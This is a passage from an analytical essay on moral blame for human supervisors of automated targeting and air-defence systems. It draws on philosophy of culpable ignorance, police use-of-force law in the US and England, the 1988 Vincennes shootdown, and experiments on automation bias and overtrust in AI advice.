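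Picek applies both conditions to the crews of armed drones. A crew has control, because the weapon does not fire until someone acts. But the crew's information comes through sensors and a chain of command, which filter out much of what people on the ground have learned. Picek concludes that the intelligence units in the field and the officers who order the drones' deployment bear more of the moral responsibility. A supervisor with a working approval button is in much the same position as the crew, so disputes about blame will mostly be about the supervisor's knowledge.

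The Encyclopedia illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a button on a gym wall, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that a woman is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John knew he was pressing a button, but not that he was starting a treadmill with someone on it. Similarly, the officer knew they were firing at a track, but not that they were firing at an airliner.

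Blame may also require that the supervisor was aware of the act's moral significance, its likely consequences and the alternatives to it. A supervisor might be unaware of an alternative if, for example, they don't know that they can defer a target in the software as well as approve or reject it.

Ignorance does not always excuse a person, however. Picek describes a range from full blame, for someone who was grossly negligent or deliberately shut out information, to full exoneration, for someone who was deceived by others or had critically little time. It is much harder to say what puts a particular person at one end or the other.

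### Rosen's argument

The philosopher Gideon Rosen has argued that we should blame people much less often than we do. In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), he defends the principle that a person who acts from ignorance is culpable for the act only if they are culpable for the ignorance.

*Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen 1999), an earlier draft, makes this principle attractive with an example. Ed is walking in the woods and strays onto private land. If he carelessly missed clear signs, he is to blame for not knowing where he was and therefore for trespassing. He is to blame for neither if he watched for signs and there were none to see. He could have looked up the property lines at the municipal office, but ordinary prudence does not require that. He would still be blameless if someone had slipped a map into his backpack without telling him, even though he could have found it by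 opening the pack.

A supervisor may have to meet a higher standard than Ed does. Rosen adds that people who entrust an expert with a high-stakes decision may fault the expert for not knowing something that was extremely difficult to find out.

From this modest principle Rosen drew a radical conclusion in 2004. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, reconstructs the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

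1. People are to blame for a wrong act either directly or because they are to blame for something earlier that led to it.
2. They are directly to blame only if they knew, when they acted, that the reasons against the act outweighed the reasons for it.
3. So if they acted from ignorance, they are to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant.
4. They are to blame for being ignorant only if the ignorance came from an earlier failure, such as not making a check, for which they are to blame.
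5. That earlier failure is subject to the same test. Either they knew at the time that they should have made the check, or they were ignorant of this too and the search moves further back.
6. So all blame begins with someone knowingly acting against their own better judgement, which philosophers call *akrasia*.
7. We can never be confident that this happened in a particular case.
8. We should therefore suspend judgement about whether anyone is to blame.

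Suppose a supervisor approves a strike on a clinic because she has not read that morning's bulletin, which listed the clinic. She forgot to read it, and she had set no reminder because it never occurred to her that she might forget. Going back through these steps, we find no point at which she thought she ought to do something and then did not do it, so on Rosen's argument she is not to blame for the deaths.

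The seventh step relies on how hard it is to know what people are thinking when they act. Someone who seems to have acted against their better judgement may have persuaded themselves that the act was fine. Or they may have known better in general but not had that knowledge in mind when they acted. Rosen doubts that we can tell these cases from real akrasia (knowingly acting against one's better judgement), even in ourselves.

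In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate*, Harman (2011) separates Rosen's account of when ignorance is culpable from his further claim that we never know that anyone is blameworthy. A critic who rejects that further claim, the seventh step of Rosen's argument, therefore still has to deal with the first six.

### Blame for what one should have noticed

FitzPatrick thinks the seventh step is the weakest. People sometimes admit that they knew better. If they feel guilty while they act, or hide what they are doing, that is good but fallible evidence that they think it is wrong. He imagines a forgetful doctor who knows she should have a colleague double-check her orders, but doesn't arrange it because she is embarrassed or wants to cut corners. Her state of mind is not hard to understand. For a supervisor, messages to colleagues and system logs may provide similar evidence. For example, a supervisor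 who edits a log to hide a skipped check probably knew the check mattered.

Even so, many careless people never think that they are doing anything wrong. FitzPatrick argues that they can still be to blame, and he rejects Rosen's requirement of knowing wrongdoing. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who sincerely believes that his treatment of poor families is acceptable. Potter has lived for years among people who disagree with him, and he has dismissed them out of arrogance and complacency. He also knows from business that it is unwise to rely on one group of analysts with a stake in the answer. Others could reasonably have expected him to apply the same caution to his moral views.

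Under FitzPatrick's rule, a person's ignorance is culpable if, given their abilities and opportunities, they could reasonably have been expected to take steps that would have prevented or cured it, and they failed to do so through akrasia (acting against their own better judgment) or through the culpable exercise of vices such as laziness, overconfidence or incuriosity. The clinic supervisor may therefore be to blame if she left the bulletin unread because she was lazy or overconfident, even though she never thought she was doing wrong.

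According to the Encyclopedia, the philosopher Neil Levy objects that it is unreasonable to expect people to correct a fault they cannot see. Potter thinks his critics are fools, so from his own point of view he has no reason to listen to them. The objection is fair in Potter's case but weaker for most supervisors. A supervisor trained to read the bulletin every morning could recognise that they had a reason to read it, whatever they thought of their own character.

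George Sher goes further than FitzPatrick. A review of his book *Who Knew* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his attack on the "searchlight view", that people are responsible only for what they are aware of doing. In one of his cases, a woman called Joliet hears noises downstairs, panics, and shoots her son, mistaking him for a burglar. In another, a ferry pilot daydreams and hits rocks marked on the chart.

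Sher holds that people can be responsible for a wrong they did not recognise if they had evidence that it was wrong, their failure to recognise this fell below an applicable standard, and the failure came from the attitudes and traits that make them who they are. Joliet's tendency to panic is part of who she is, so the shooting meets the last condition. The standard depends on what the person was able to notice and what they needed to notice to do their duty. A supervisor's duties therefore raise the standard, but not beyond what the supervisor is able to notice.

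One difficulty is that people cannot simply decide to notice something. Sher accepts this and gives up the requirement of control. Others try to keep it, for instance by arguing that people can control how vigilant they are. The Encyclopedia also attributes to Levy and Matthew Talbert the worry that we see a bad result and wrongly infer that the person did not care. Against this, it cites research from 2019 suggesting that people judge cases of forgetting mainly by whether the person had an adequate chance to remember.

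Sher's reviewer has a different reservation. When we call the ferry pilot responsible, we may be thinking about whether he should keep his licence, whether he should go to prison, or what sort of friend he is, and the answers may differ. A lapse of attention that reveals no bad attitude is a good reason to doubt that someone should be on watch, but a much weaker reason to condemn them. FitzPatrick's account is therefore the safer guide to blame, while Sher's may be more useful for deciding who is fit to supervise.

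### Four supervisors, one death

Suppose a targeting system mixes up the records of two vehicles and labels a parked bakery van as a rocket launcher. The supervisor has ten minutes, which is enough time to ask a drone crew for a closer look that would reveal the mistake. But few drones are free, and sensible standing orders reserve them for doubtful labels. The supervisor approves the strike without asking, and it kills the driver. The table lists four versions of this case, ordered from the most blameworthy supervisor to the least. They differ only in what the supervisor knew or could have known.

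| Supervisor | Wrong given the facts? | Wrong given the evidence? | Wrong given the supervisor's beliefs? | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected an error and approved anyway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recklessness |
| Closed a displayed warning without reading it | Yes | Yes | No | Negligence, or worse |
| Never learned the known error rate | Yes | Yes | No | Usually negligence |
| Was misled by a hidden fault | Yes | No | No | None |

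All four caused the same death, so the death cannot explain the ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman holds that consequences never add to blame, even when the person foresaw them, so he would assign equal blame to the two drivers who forgot to have their brakes checked.

**The supervisor who suspected an error** noticed a loading hatch and a shop's name on the van, thought that the label might well be wrong, and approved the strike anyway. This is recklessness, because the supervisor consciously took an unjustified risk with someone's life. The van was not moving, and a closer look would have taken a few minutes of a drone's time. If the supervisor also thought "I shouldn't approve this", blame would be compatible even with Rosen's argument, though he would doubt that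 we could establish it.

A supervisor who thought "it's probably fine" is harder for Rosen to blame, because the supervisor did not believe that approving was wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* notes a plausible argument that someone who *believes* an act is wrong is not excused by failing to *know* it, but a supervisor who only suspects that approving is wrong does not yet believe it. Alexander Guerrero gives a better answer. He argues that people can be blameworthy for going ahead when they realise that an act might well be wrong, because morality calls for restraint when we are unsure what harm we may do. That principle fits the van case better than the missile track case, where holding fire could also kill. An officer who fires despite some doubt is reckless only if the evidence did not justify taking the risk.

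**The supervisor who closed the warning** without reading it was negligent, because a reasonable person would have read that the records might belong to another vehicle and asked for a closer look. This supervisor is less to blame than the one with suspicions, who considered that the driver might be innocent and went ahead anyway.

The gap narrows if the supervisor knew that warnings matter but did not think about it at that moment. Several philosophers hold that a belief can count toward blame even when the person is not thinking of it. Otherwise people could avoid blame by not thinking about what they were doing. The gap disappears if the supervisor avoided the warning in order to have an excuse. FitzPatrick calls this *affected ignorance*, a term taken from Thomas Aquinas. It is at least as bad as acting on a suspicion, since the person has arranged in advance not to know.

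**The supervisor who never learned the error rate** did not know that, according to its manual, the system wrongly labels one parked van in five. Anyone who knew this would have had reason to ask for a closer look. Blame for the approval depends on tracing, which means basing that blame on the earlier failure to learn the rate. It also depends on why the supervisor did not learn it. A supervisor who skipped the training out of laziness is negligent, but one whose command never provided the manual may not be at fault.

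The supervisor who closed the warning should usually be blamed more than the one who missed the training. The warning concerned this particular van and appeared just when the supervisor was deciding whether to strike it, and it is more reasonable to expect someone to act on evidence that specific and timely. Some would blame the untrained supervisor more, because that failure lasted for months, left plenty of time to correct it, and put everyone whose vehicle came up on the screen at risk. That supervisor should be blamed more if they knowingly avoided the training and the other had only an isolated lapse.

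The ignorance must also have made a difference to the outcome. If the manual had given an error rate of one in 100,000, reading it would not have led a careful supervisor to ask for a closer look. The supervisor would still be to blame for neglecting the training, but not for the driver's death.

**The supervisor misled by the hidden fault** read everything, knew this version's very low error rate and saw nothing odd about the van. This supervisor could still have asked for a closer look, just as Ed could have gone to the municipal office. But the standing orders were sensible and the supervisor had no reason to doubt the label, so there is no failure to blame the supervisor for.

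Someone other than the supervisor may have known about the fault. Picek holds that people who have morally relevant information must pass it on, and that a commander who withholds it becomes responsible for the effects. If an engineer had found the fault weeks earlier and kept quiet to protect a contract, that engineer would be more to blame for the driver's death than a supervisor who carelessly closed a warning.

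## Time pressure as an excuse, and who created the pressure

An air-defence officer who says "I had 40 seconds" may mean that there was no time for more checks, that nobody thinks clearly at that speed, or that waiting would have led to deaths. An officer can be entitled to one of these defences but not the others.

### What haste does to a decision

A supervisor can check less when time is short, and this changes what a reasonable person would do. Nobody can fault the officer for not consulting a superior, because no careful officer could have reached one in 40 seconds. But time pressure excuses skipping only the checks there was no time to make. If the track's height was on the screen and took two seconds to read, a reasonable officer would have read it.

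Having too little time to check is not a reason to fire. Suppose a system recommends a strike on a parked lorry and withdraws the recommendation after 40 seconds, though the lorry will be there all week. A careful supervisor who cannot confirm the label in that time would let the deadline pass, because doing so harms nobody.

Haste can also impair attention and reasoning. Suppose the officer does look at the height but, under stress, mistakes a climbing track for a descending one. The correct figure was available, so the evidence did not justify the launch and the officer needs an excuse. The excuse is good if most well-trained officers would have made the same mistake under the same stress, which experiments can help to establish, but poor if the officer's training covered this mistake and colleagues rarely make it.

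Sometimes delay is dangerous. If the track is a missile, every second spent checking brings it closer to the people below. The officer may then be right to fire on evidence that would be too weak if there were an hour to check, though how weak it can be depends on what is at stake in firing and in waiting. In that case the time pressure is a justification rather than an excuse, because even an officer with perfect concentration should do the same.

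Time pressure can rattle an officer, leave too little time to check, and make delay dangerous. These effects often occur together, but they need not. A colleague who shouts "fire!" about a track that is still ten minutes away may rattle the officer even though checking is possible and carries no risk. Another officer may stay calm, make every check that a close track allows, remain unsure and still be right to fire. An investigator who treats time pressure as a single excuse will be too lenient with the first officer, who only needed to wait, and will treat the second as needing forgiveness for a correct decision.

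### Tracing the pressure to its source

Even a good excuse can fail if the supervisor is to blame for needing it. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. The doctor did not know of the danger, but would have learned of it by reading a recent medical journal. Smith calls the failure to read the journal the "benighting act" and the treatment the "unwitting wrongful act". On a tracing account, the doctor's blame for the treatment rests on the failure to read. Smith asks whether the doctor is to blame for both acts or only for the first. The two drivers who forgot to have their brakes checked raise the same puzzle.

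Tracing works in much the same way when an earlier choice leaves someone short of time rather than knowledge. The choice must have been blameworthy when the person made it, and it must have foreseeably raised the risk of this kind of mistake. It must also be likely that the supervisor would have avoided the death with more time.

Haste is in one respect a weaker excuse than ignorance, because a supervisor with ten seconds left usually knows which checks are missing, whereas the doctor didn't know that anything was missing. When delay would do no harm, that knowledge is a reason to refuse.

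If an enemy created the pressure, there may be no earlier fault to find. An enemy that launches missiles along a civil air route leaves the officer 40 seconds to decide and makes airliners harder to tell apart from weapons. It may deserve much of the blame if an airliner is destroyed. But the passengers did not create the pressure, so the officer still owes them every check that time allows. Commanders also owe them preparation in the months before the attack, such as putting airline timetables on the console or rehearsing the radio call, because they know that enemies attack quickly.

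Now suppose the track first appeared four minutes before it would reach the city, and the officer spent most of that time on a private phone call. With 40 seconds left, the people in the city are in as much danger as if the enemy alone had caused the hurry, so firing may still be right. Telling the officer to hold fire as a penalty for the call would put those people at risk for someone else's fault. But if a check in the first minute would have revealed an airliner, the officer is to blame for the deaths because of the earlier decision to ignore the screen, even if the launch was justified at the moment of firing. An officer who lost the same minutes giving first aid to a collapsed colleague would have made no culpable choice, so tracing would give no grounds for blame.

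Time pressure raises a different problem when a superior creates it, especially in target approval. If a commander demands 200 approvals in a shift, the supervisor may have two minutes for each, even though most of the targets are buildings, which cannot move. The pressure is real to the supervisor, who may lose the post for working slowly. But it does not justify approving a doubtful target, because taking an extra hour would endanger nobody. At most the supervisor has an excuse, and its strength depends on the consequences they would have faced for refusing and on whether the software allowed them to defer a target. The tempo of American strikes before the one on the school in Minab raises this question on a large scale.

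When time pressure excuses the supervisor, the conduct of the commander who created it must still be judged separately, because the excuse shows only that the supervisor is not at fault. A commander who demanded 200 approvals to impress a visiting minister is to blame. A commander who set a fast pace because rockets were landing on a town, and who added staff to keep the checks, may not be, and in that case nobody is to blame. If the supervisor saw that a label was probably wrong and approved it to meet the quota of 200, the supervisor and the commander are both at fault, and neither's fault reduces the other's.

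### Split-second killings by police in American law

Courts have long judged killings by police who acted in a hurry. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), officers had injured a diabetic man after his rush to buy orange juice made them suspicious. The US Supreme Court held that force during a stop or arrest is constitutional if it is reasonable from "the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene", without hindsight. Judges must also allow for the "split-second judgments" that police often have to make. An officer who makes an honest but unreasonable mistake still fails this test.

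Some lower courts went further and looked only at the instant of danger. In the US Supreme Court case *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), an officer near Houston named Roberto Felix stopped a driver, Ashtian Barnes, over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive off, Felix jumped onto the doorsill. With his head above the roof, he couldn't see into the car, and he fired two shots that killed Barnes. Two seconds passed between the jump and the first shot. The lower courts considered only those two seconds and ruled for Felix, because an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life.

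The justices unanimously rejected that approach and held that the inquiry "has no time limit". Earlier events can help either side, because they can show why a reasonable officer would have taken an ambiguous movement for a threat, or why the officer should have seen that it was innocent.

In *Barnes*, the Court left open whether it counts against an officer that the officer created the danger. It required courts to consider the minutes before a shooting when working out what the officer should have believed, which is a question about evidence. It did not decide whether courts may also use those minutes to find the officer at fault for the emergency, which is tracing. If an air-defence officer had heard at the start of the watch that an airliner was running late, that would bear on what the officer should have believed about the track. The private phone call would bear on why so little time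 was left.

American appeals courts disagree about the open question of whether an officer's role in creating the danger matters when judging the use of deadly force. Higginbotham (2025) listed their positions in *Barnes v. Felix* when the case returned to the lower court. The Sixth Circuit has held that deadly force may be excessive when an officer unreasonably enters a dangerous situation, while the Fourth Circuit has held that the reasonableness of creating the danger is irrelevant.

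In 2024, Judge Higginbotham wrote that he would find the shooting unreasonable if he were free to consider all the circumstances. In September 2025 he was free to do so, and he wrote the opinion that ruled for Felix again. He reasoned that a fleeing driver on a busy toll road endangers others, that Felix had only bad options, and that stepping onto the car was a reasonable one. Fomby and Fomby (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, object on behalf of Barnes's mother that nothing in the case had changed between the two opinions. They argue that the ruling in effect lets police shoot any driver who might flee.

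The petition is advocacy, but the reversal is striking. The law around the case had changed. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by three colleagues, had written separately in *Barnes* about the dangers that fleeing drivers pose, and Higginbotham relied heavily on that opinion. Higginbotham did at least ask whether the jump was reasonable, which is what tracing requires. His answer is open to doubt, because Felix could have let a man suspected of owing tolls drive away and looked for the car later. Kavanaugh discusses this option and warns that police might not find the driver, who might hurt someone in the meantime.

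The Supreme Court has since declined to hear an appeal over a similar shooting. Police1's *Supreme Court declines to hear appeal, ending lawsuit against Minn. troopers* (2026) reported that lower courts had found that a Minnesota trooper acted reasonably in killing Ricky Cobb, who tried to drive off while another trooper was leaning into the car. The refusal left that result in place but set no precedent.

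### Honest and reasonable mistakes in English law

In an English criminal court, a person who claims self-defence can rely on an honest belief that they were under attack, even if the belief was unreasonable. The force must still have been reasonable in the situation they believed they were in, and the more unreasonable the belief, the harder it is to persuade a jury that it was honest. In a civil claim for compensation, the mistake must also have been reasonable.

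The European Court of Human Rights examined the criminal law's test of honest belief in *Da Silva v. United Kingdom* (2016). In July 2005, the day after a failed bomb attack on London, police mistook a Brazilian electrician, Jean Charles de Menezes, for one of the suspects and shot him dead on an Underground train. Prosecutors charged no individual officer. His family argued that the test was too lenient, but the Court found that it did not differ much from the Court's own approach, which treats reasonableness mainly as evidence of whether the belief was genuine. In 2007 a jury had convicted the police force of a health and safety offence over the way it ran the operation. The men who fired had acted on what others told them, but the court that convicted the force needed more than an excuse for the men and had to find failings in the operation.

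Courts have disagreed about whether the criminal or the civil test applies in police misconduct proceedings. In 2015, an officer code-named W80 shot Jermaine Baker dead during an operation to stop a prisoner's escape, believing that Baker was reaching for a gun. One court held that the criminal test applied to W80's misconduct case, and the Court of Appeal held that neither test did. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that the civil test applied, so an officer could lose their job over an honest mistake if it was unreasonable.

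That rule lasted three years. The government ordered a review after a jury acquitted the officer who had killed Chris Kaba in 2022. *Recommendations by Tim Godwin and Adrian Fulford to the Lord Chancellor* advised replacing the rule with the criminal test. A briefing by the law firm Weightmans, *Police misconduct and use of force*, quotes the standard that has applied since 30 June 2026, under which officers "only use force when they honestly believe this to be necessary". The force must still be necessary, proportionate and reasonable.

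The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, had argued for keeping the civil test. The IOPC's *Policy on applying the amended use of force standard of professional behaviour* (2026) shows that "criminal test" refers only to the officer's belief. Misconduct panels still decide the facts on the balance of probabilities, meaning a finding need only be more likely than not. The civil test still formally applies to allegations that came to light before 30 June, but the IOPC will generally not pursue a case that depends on it, reasoning that officers would otherwise face dismissal for conduct that is no longer misconduct.

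A minister defended the change by telling the UK Parliament that "hesitation and second-guessing can cost lives". The civil test already allowed for this, because a reasonable officer acts sooner when waiting is dangerous. The new rule also protects officers whose mistake no reasonable officer would have made even in the same hurry. The minister's better argument is that officers cannot predict what a panel will later call reasonable, and may hesitate because they fear its judgment.

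Critics doubt that the benefits of this outweigh the drawbacks. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a speaker in the House of Lords objected that officers could now rely on unreasonable beliefs and that the government had not consulted the public. The University of Bristol's *The Legal Test for Use of Force in Police Misconduct Proceedings* recommends a separate test for misconduct proceedings, on the ground that they also exist to help officers and forces learn.

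The change matters where police act on automated alerts. Suppose an officer shoots someone because a detection system reported a gun, though a glance at the image would have shown a phone. Under the civil test, a panel would have asked whether the officer had time for that glance, but under the new test the answer matters only as evidence of whether the officer was sincere.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

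On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays the tracks to the crew. Its tapes allowed Rear Admiral William Fogarty to reconstruct the event almost second by second in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). In Greenwich time, with distances in nautical miles, it went as follows:

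- **06:43** The *Vincennes* opens fire on Iranian gunboats. One of them had shot at its helicopter about half an hour earlier.
- **06:47** Flight 655 takes off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft share. Aegis detects it 47 miles away.
- **06:49** The ship begins radio warnings, which the airliner never answers.
- **06:50** Crew members hear a report that the aircraft is an F-14, an Iranian fighter. Around this time a gun fails, and the ship turns so sharply that it heels over.
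- **06:51** With the aircraft 28 miles away, the captain, Will Rogers, reports that he intends to fire at 20 miles unless it turns back. His superiors agree but tell him to warn it first.
- **06:52** The aircraft passes the 20-mile mark, and Rogers holds fire.
- **06:54:05** Rogers turns the firing key. Two missiles leave 17 seconds later and hit the airliner 8 miles from the ship.

Rogers had known of a possible threat for about four minutes, but he effectively had less than one minute to decide. In that time he heard an account of the aircraft that differed from what Aegis had recorded.

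| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew told the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A civilian transponder code throughout the flight | An F-14 sending a military code |
| Height | Climbing steadily, to 13,500 feet when hit | Descending towards the ship |
| Route | Inside a civil air corridor 20 miles wide | Off its route and moving into an attack position |

The military code may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left the device that reads such codes pointed at the airport. The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the petty officer who made them had a console that would have shown the height rising. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way rejects information that does not fit. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without looking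 at the console in front of him. Rogers's large screens could not show height as it changed, and he was mostly watching the gunboats.

Time pressure affects each man's blame differently. Rogers can best claim that delay was dangerous, because the navy believed Iranian aircraft could launch missiles from up to 13 miles away. Stress may excuse the petty officer, who misread or ignored his own screen. The adviser could have checked the aircraft's altitude in a second or two, so lack of time does not explain why he did not, and he too would have to cite stress as his excuse.

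The senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much these errors mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive. Crowe concluded that nobody aboard the ship had acted culpably and that Iran bore the principal responsibility, because its gunboats had started the fight and it had let an airliner fly into it. The Secretary of Defense approved the findings as amended. Another copy of the US Department of Defense report shows that he also had an administrative censure withdrawn.

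Crowe had a personal stake. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its corridor, and Fogarty found both claims false. Crowe also called the airliner's failure to answer the warnings negligent. But Fogarty found that such warnings did not make clear which aircraft they addressed, so silence was weaker evidence of hostility than it seemed in the control room.

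Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have acted the same way. If so, the default mattered more than the mistaken label. That default came from superiors, who had ordered ships to treat every track that originated in Iran as an assumed enemy, though airliners used Bandar Abbas daily. Crist had the guidance corrected afterwards. Superiors had also sent the ship at short notice, so it missed two exercises designed for the region. The ship had one radio for civil frequencies, which it kept on the distress channel, and changing the setting could take an hour. The crew therefore lacked some checks for reasons unrelated to the final seven minutes.

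Tracing the time pressure back also leads to choices Rogers had made. Before reaching the Gulf, he had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him and left a less experienced one in the post that should have double-checked reports. Crist judged that Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen the harm, because the arrangement had worked in drills. Rogers's pursuit of the gunboats is more questionable. doc.surf's *Iran Air Flight 655*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that some analysts blamed his aggressiveness. Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters, where the rules of engagement allowed pursuit only while the hostile force remained an immediate threat. If the boats were still an immediate threat, the enemy created the emergency in which Rogers had to judge the aircraft; otherwise, he partly created it himself. The fight had taken his ship to within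 a mile of the centre of a civil air route he knew about.

President Reagan sent Iran a note of deep regret but no formal apology. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians who died, without admitting legal liability. The amount was $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others.

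## How automated advice and haste change human judgement

The petty officer on the *Vincennes* who misread the aircraft's altitude has a good excuse only if most well-trained sailors would have made the same mistake under the same stress. Psychologists can test this indirectly by putting many people through similar decisions and counting how many make mistakes.

People can rely too much or too little on automated advice. Automation bias includes acting on a wrong recommendation and failing to act because no alarm sounded. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting automated advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the *Vincennes* as an example of algorithm aversion because the crew acted against correct data from Aegis. The example fits only loosely, since the men who misinformed the captain seem to have overlooked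 or misread the data rather than weighed and rejected it.

### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two simulated drone missions, one with 135 participants from a university and one with 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. They then received a robot's opinion, which disagreed with theirs at random half the time, before answering again and deciding whether to fire a missile.

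When the robot disagreed with them, people reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Their first answers were right 72.1 and 65.0 per cent of the time, but after a disagreement accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and 41.3 per cent, which is below chance, in the second. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their minds in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking, gesturing humanoid and 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box, which is much more like the labels on a targeting screen.

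The participants had some reason to reverse their answers. The symbol had gone, so they could not check their answer. Their average confidence in it was only about 55 on a scale of 0 to 100, and those who switched had started out less sure than those who did not. Participants in the second experiment also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Their mistake was to believe this with so little evidence, since the robot had told them it could make mistakes and nobody had told them how often it was right.

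The images appeared briefly, but participants had unlimited time to answer, so these results do not show how a deadline affects judgement. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task resembles no real military procedure, and they call for studies of soldiers, police and emergency medical staff. Participants were more reluctant to abandon a civilian identification than an enemy one, which suggests that they resisted advice to kill more than advice to hold fire.

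### Identifying aircraft in seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

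Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people trust it more than no familiarity does. With an AI adviser, people who had failed every practice round changed their answer more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. These figures include changes for the better and for the worse, so they measure reliance on advice more than error.

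The switching rate was about three percentage points higher in the harder rounds. But those rounds allowed less time, hid more of the aircraft, and always came second, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of haste.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or under and had attended university. The main analysis covered only the easier rounds, in which a participant could confirm the answer by comparing the aircraft with a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for members of the public.

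Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. To judge a supervisor's excuse, it is more useful to know how often people follow the AI when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues estimated this rate at about 18 per cent for the public and 8 per cent for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would mean that cadets were no less prone to algorithm aversion. That figure is doubtful because the analysis probably includes cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. The analysis covers 516 rounds, nearly all of the roughly 524 rounds with AI advice one would expect from 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions.

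The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is a more secure finding, but training may not be the cause. The cadets had chosen a military career, knew more about AI and took part three years later than the public. They also got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, which is close to chance. The cadets responded sensibly to what the researchers told them about reliability, switching nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing.

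The system's errors are likely to be harder to catch in a command post than in this survey. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A supervisor whose system has been right a thousand times may be more likely to miss its next error than a cadet who has used an unfamiliar adviser for ten rounds.

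### Moral advice to cadets

Cadets may also be easier to sway when they can't settle the question by looking at a picture. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work in a simulated command centre for three months, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. The cadets then considered an imaginary war and chose, on a five-point scale, how to divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians.

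The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answer, and the proportion who did so was almost the same with the robot adviser (49 per cent) as with the human one (48 per cent). The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. About half of the 30 ended with their original answer.

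No group of cadets answered three times without advice, so second thoughts may explain some of the changes. The dilemma also had no agreed correct answer, so changing one's mind was not an error. The result still matters for target approval, because a supervisor must judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive as well as whether the target is labelled correctly. If that judgement changes with each new recommendation, it is a weak independent check. The human adviser had an equal effect, which suggests that the problem is deference to trusted colleagues in general and that replacing the software with a person would not solve it.

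### Time before the advice and time after it

Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 American emergency clinicians and reviewed experiments on AI advice under time pressure. In those experiments, people relied more on the AI when they had little time to look at a case before the advice arrived. When they had enough time after it arrived, they evaluated the advice better and followed it blindly less often.

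The order in which an officer sees information matters, as well as the total time. An officer with 40 seconds could spend the first ten checking the track's speed and height before seeing the system's label. If the label appears at once, the officer reads every later number knowing the system's conclusion.

An older experiment suggests that hearing the advice first can have a strong effect. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), participants tried to pick out a terrorist from a group. None of those who worked unaided chose person C, but 35 per cent of those who first learned that an AI had chosen C also chose C, explaining that they trusted the AI.

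The drone and aircraft experiments, by contrast, made participants commit to a judgement before they saw any advice. Many supervisors, including Maven's analysts, see the AI's label first, so their error rate may be higher than the cadets' 8 per cent.

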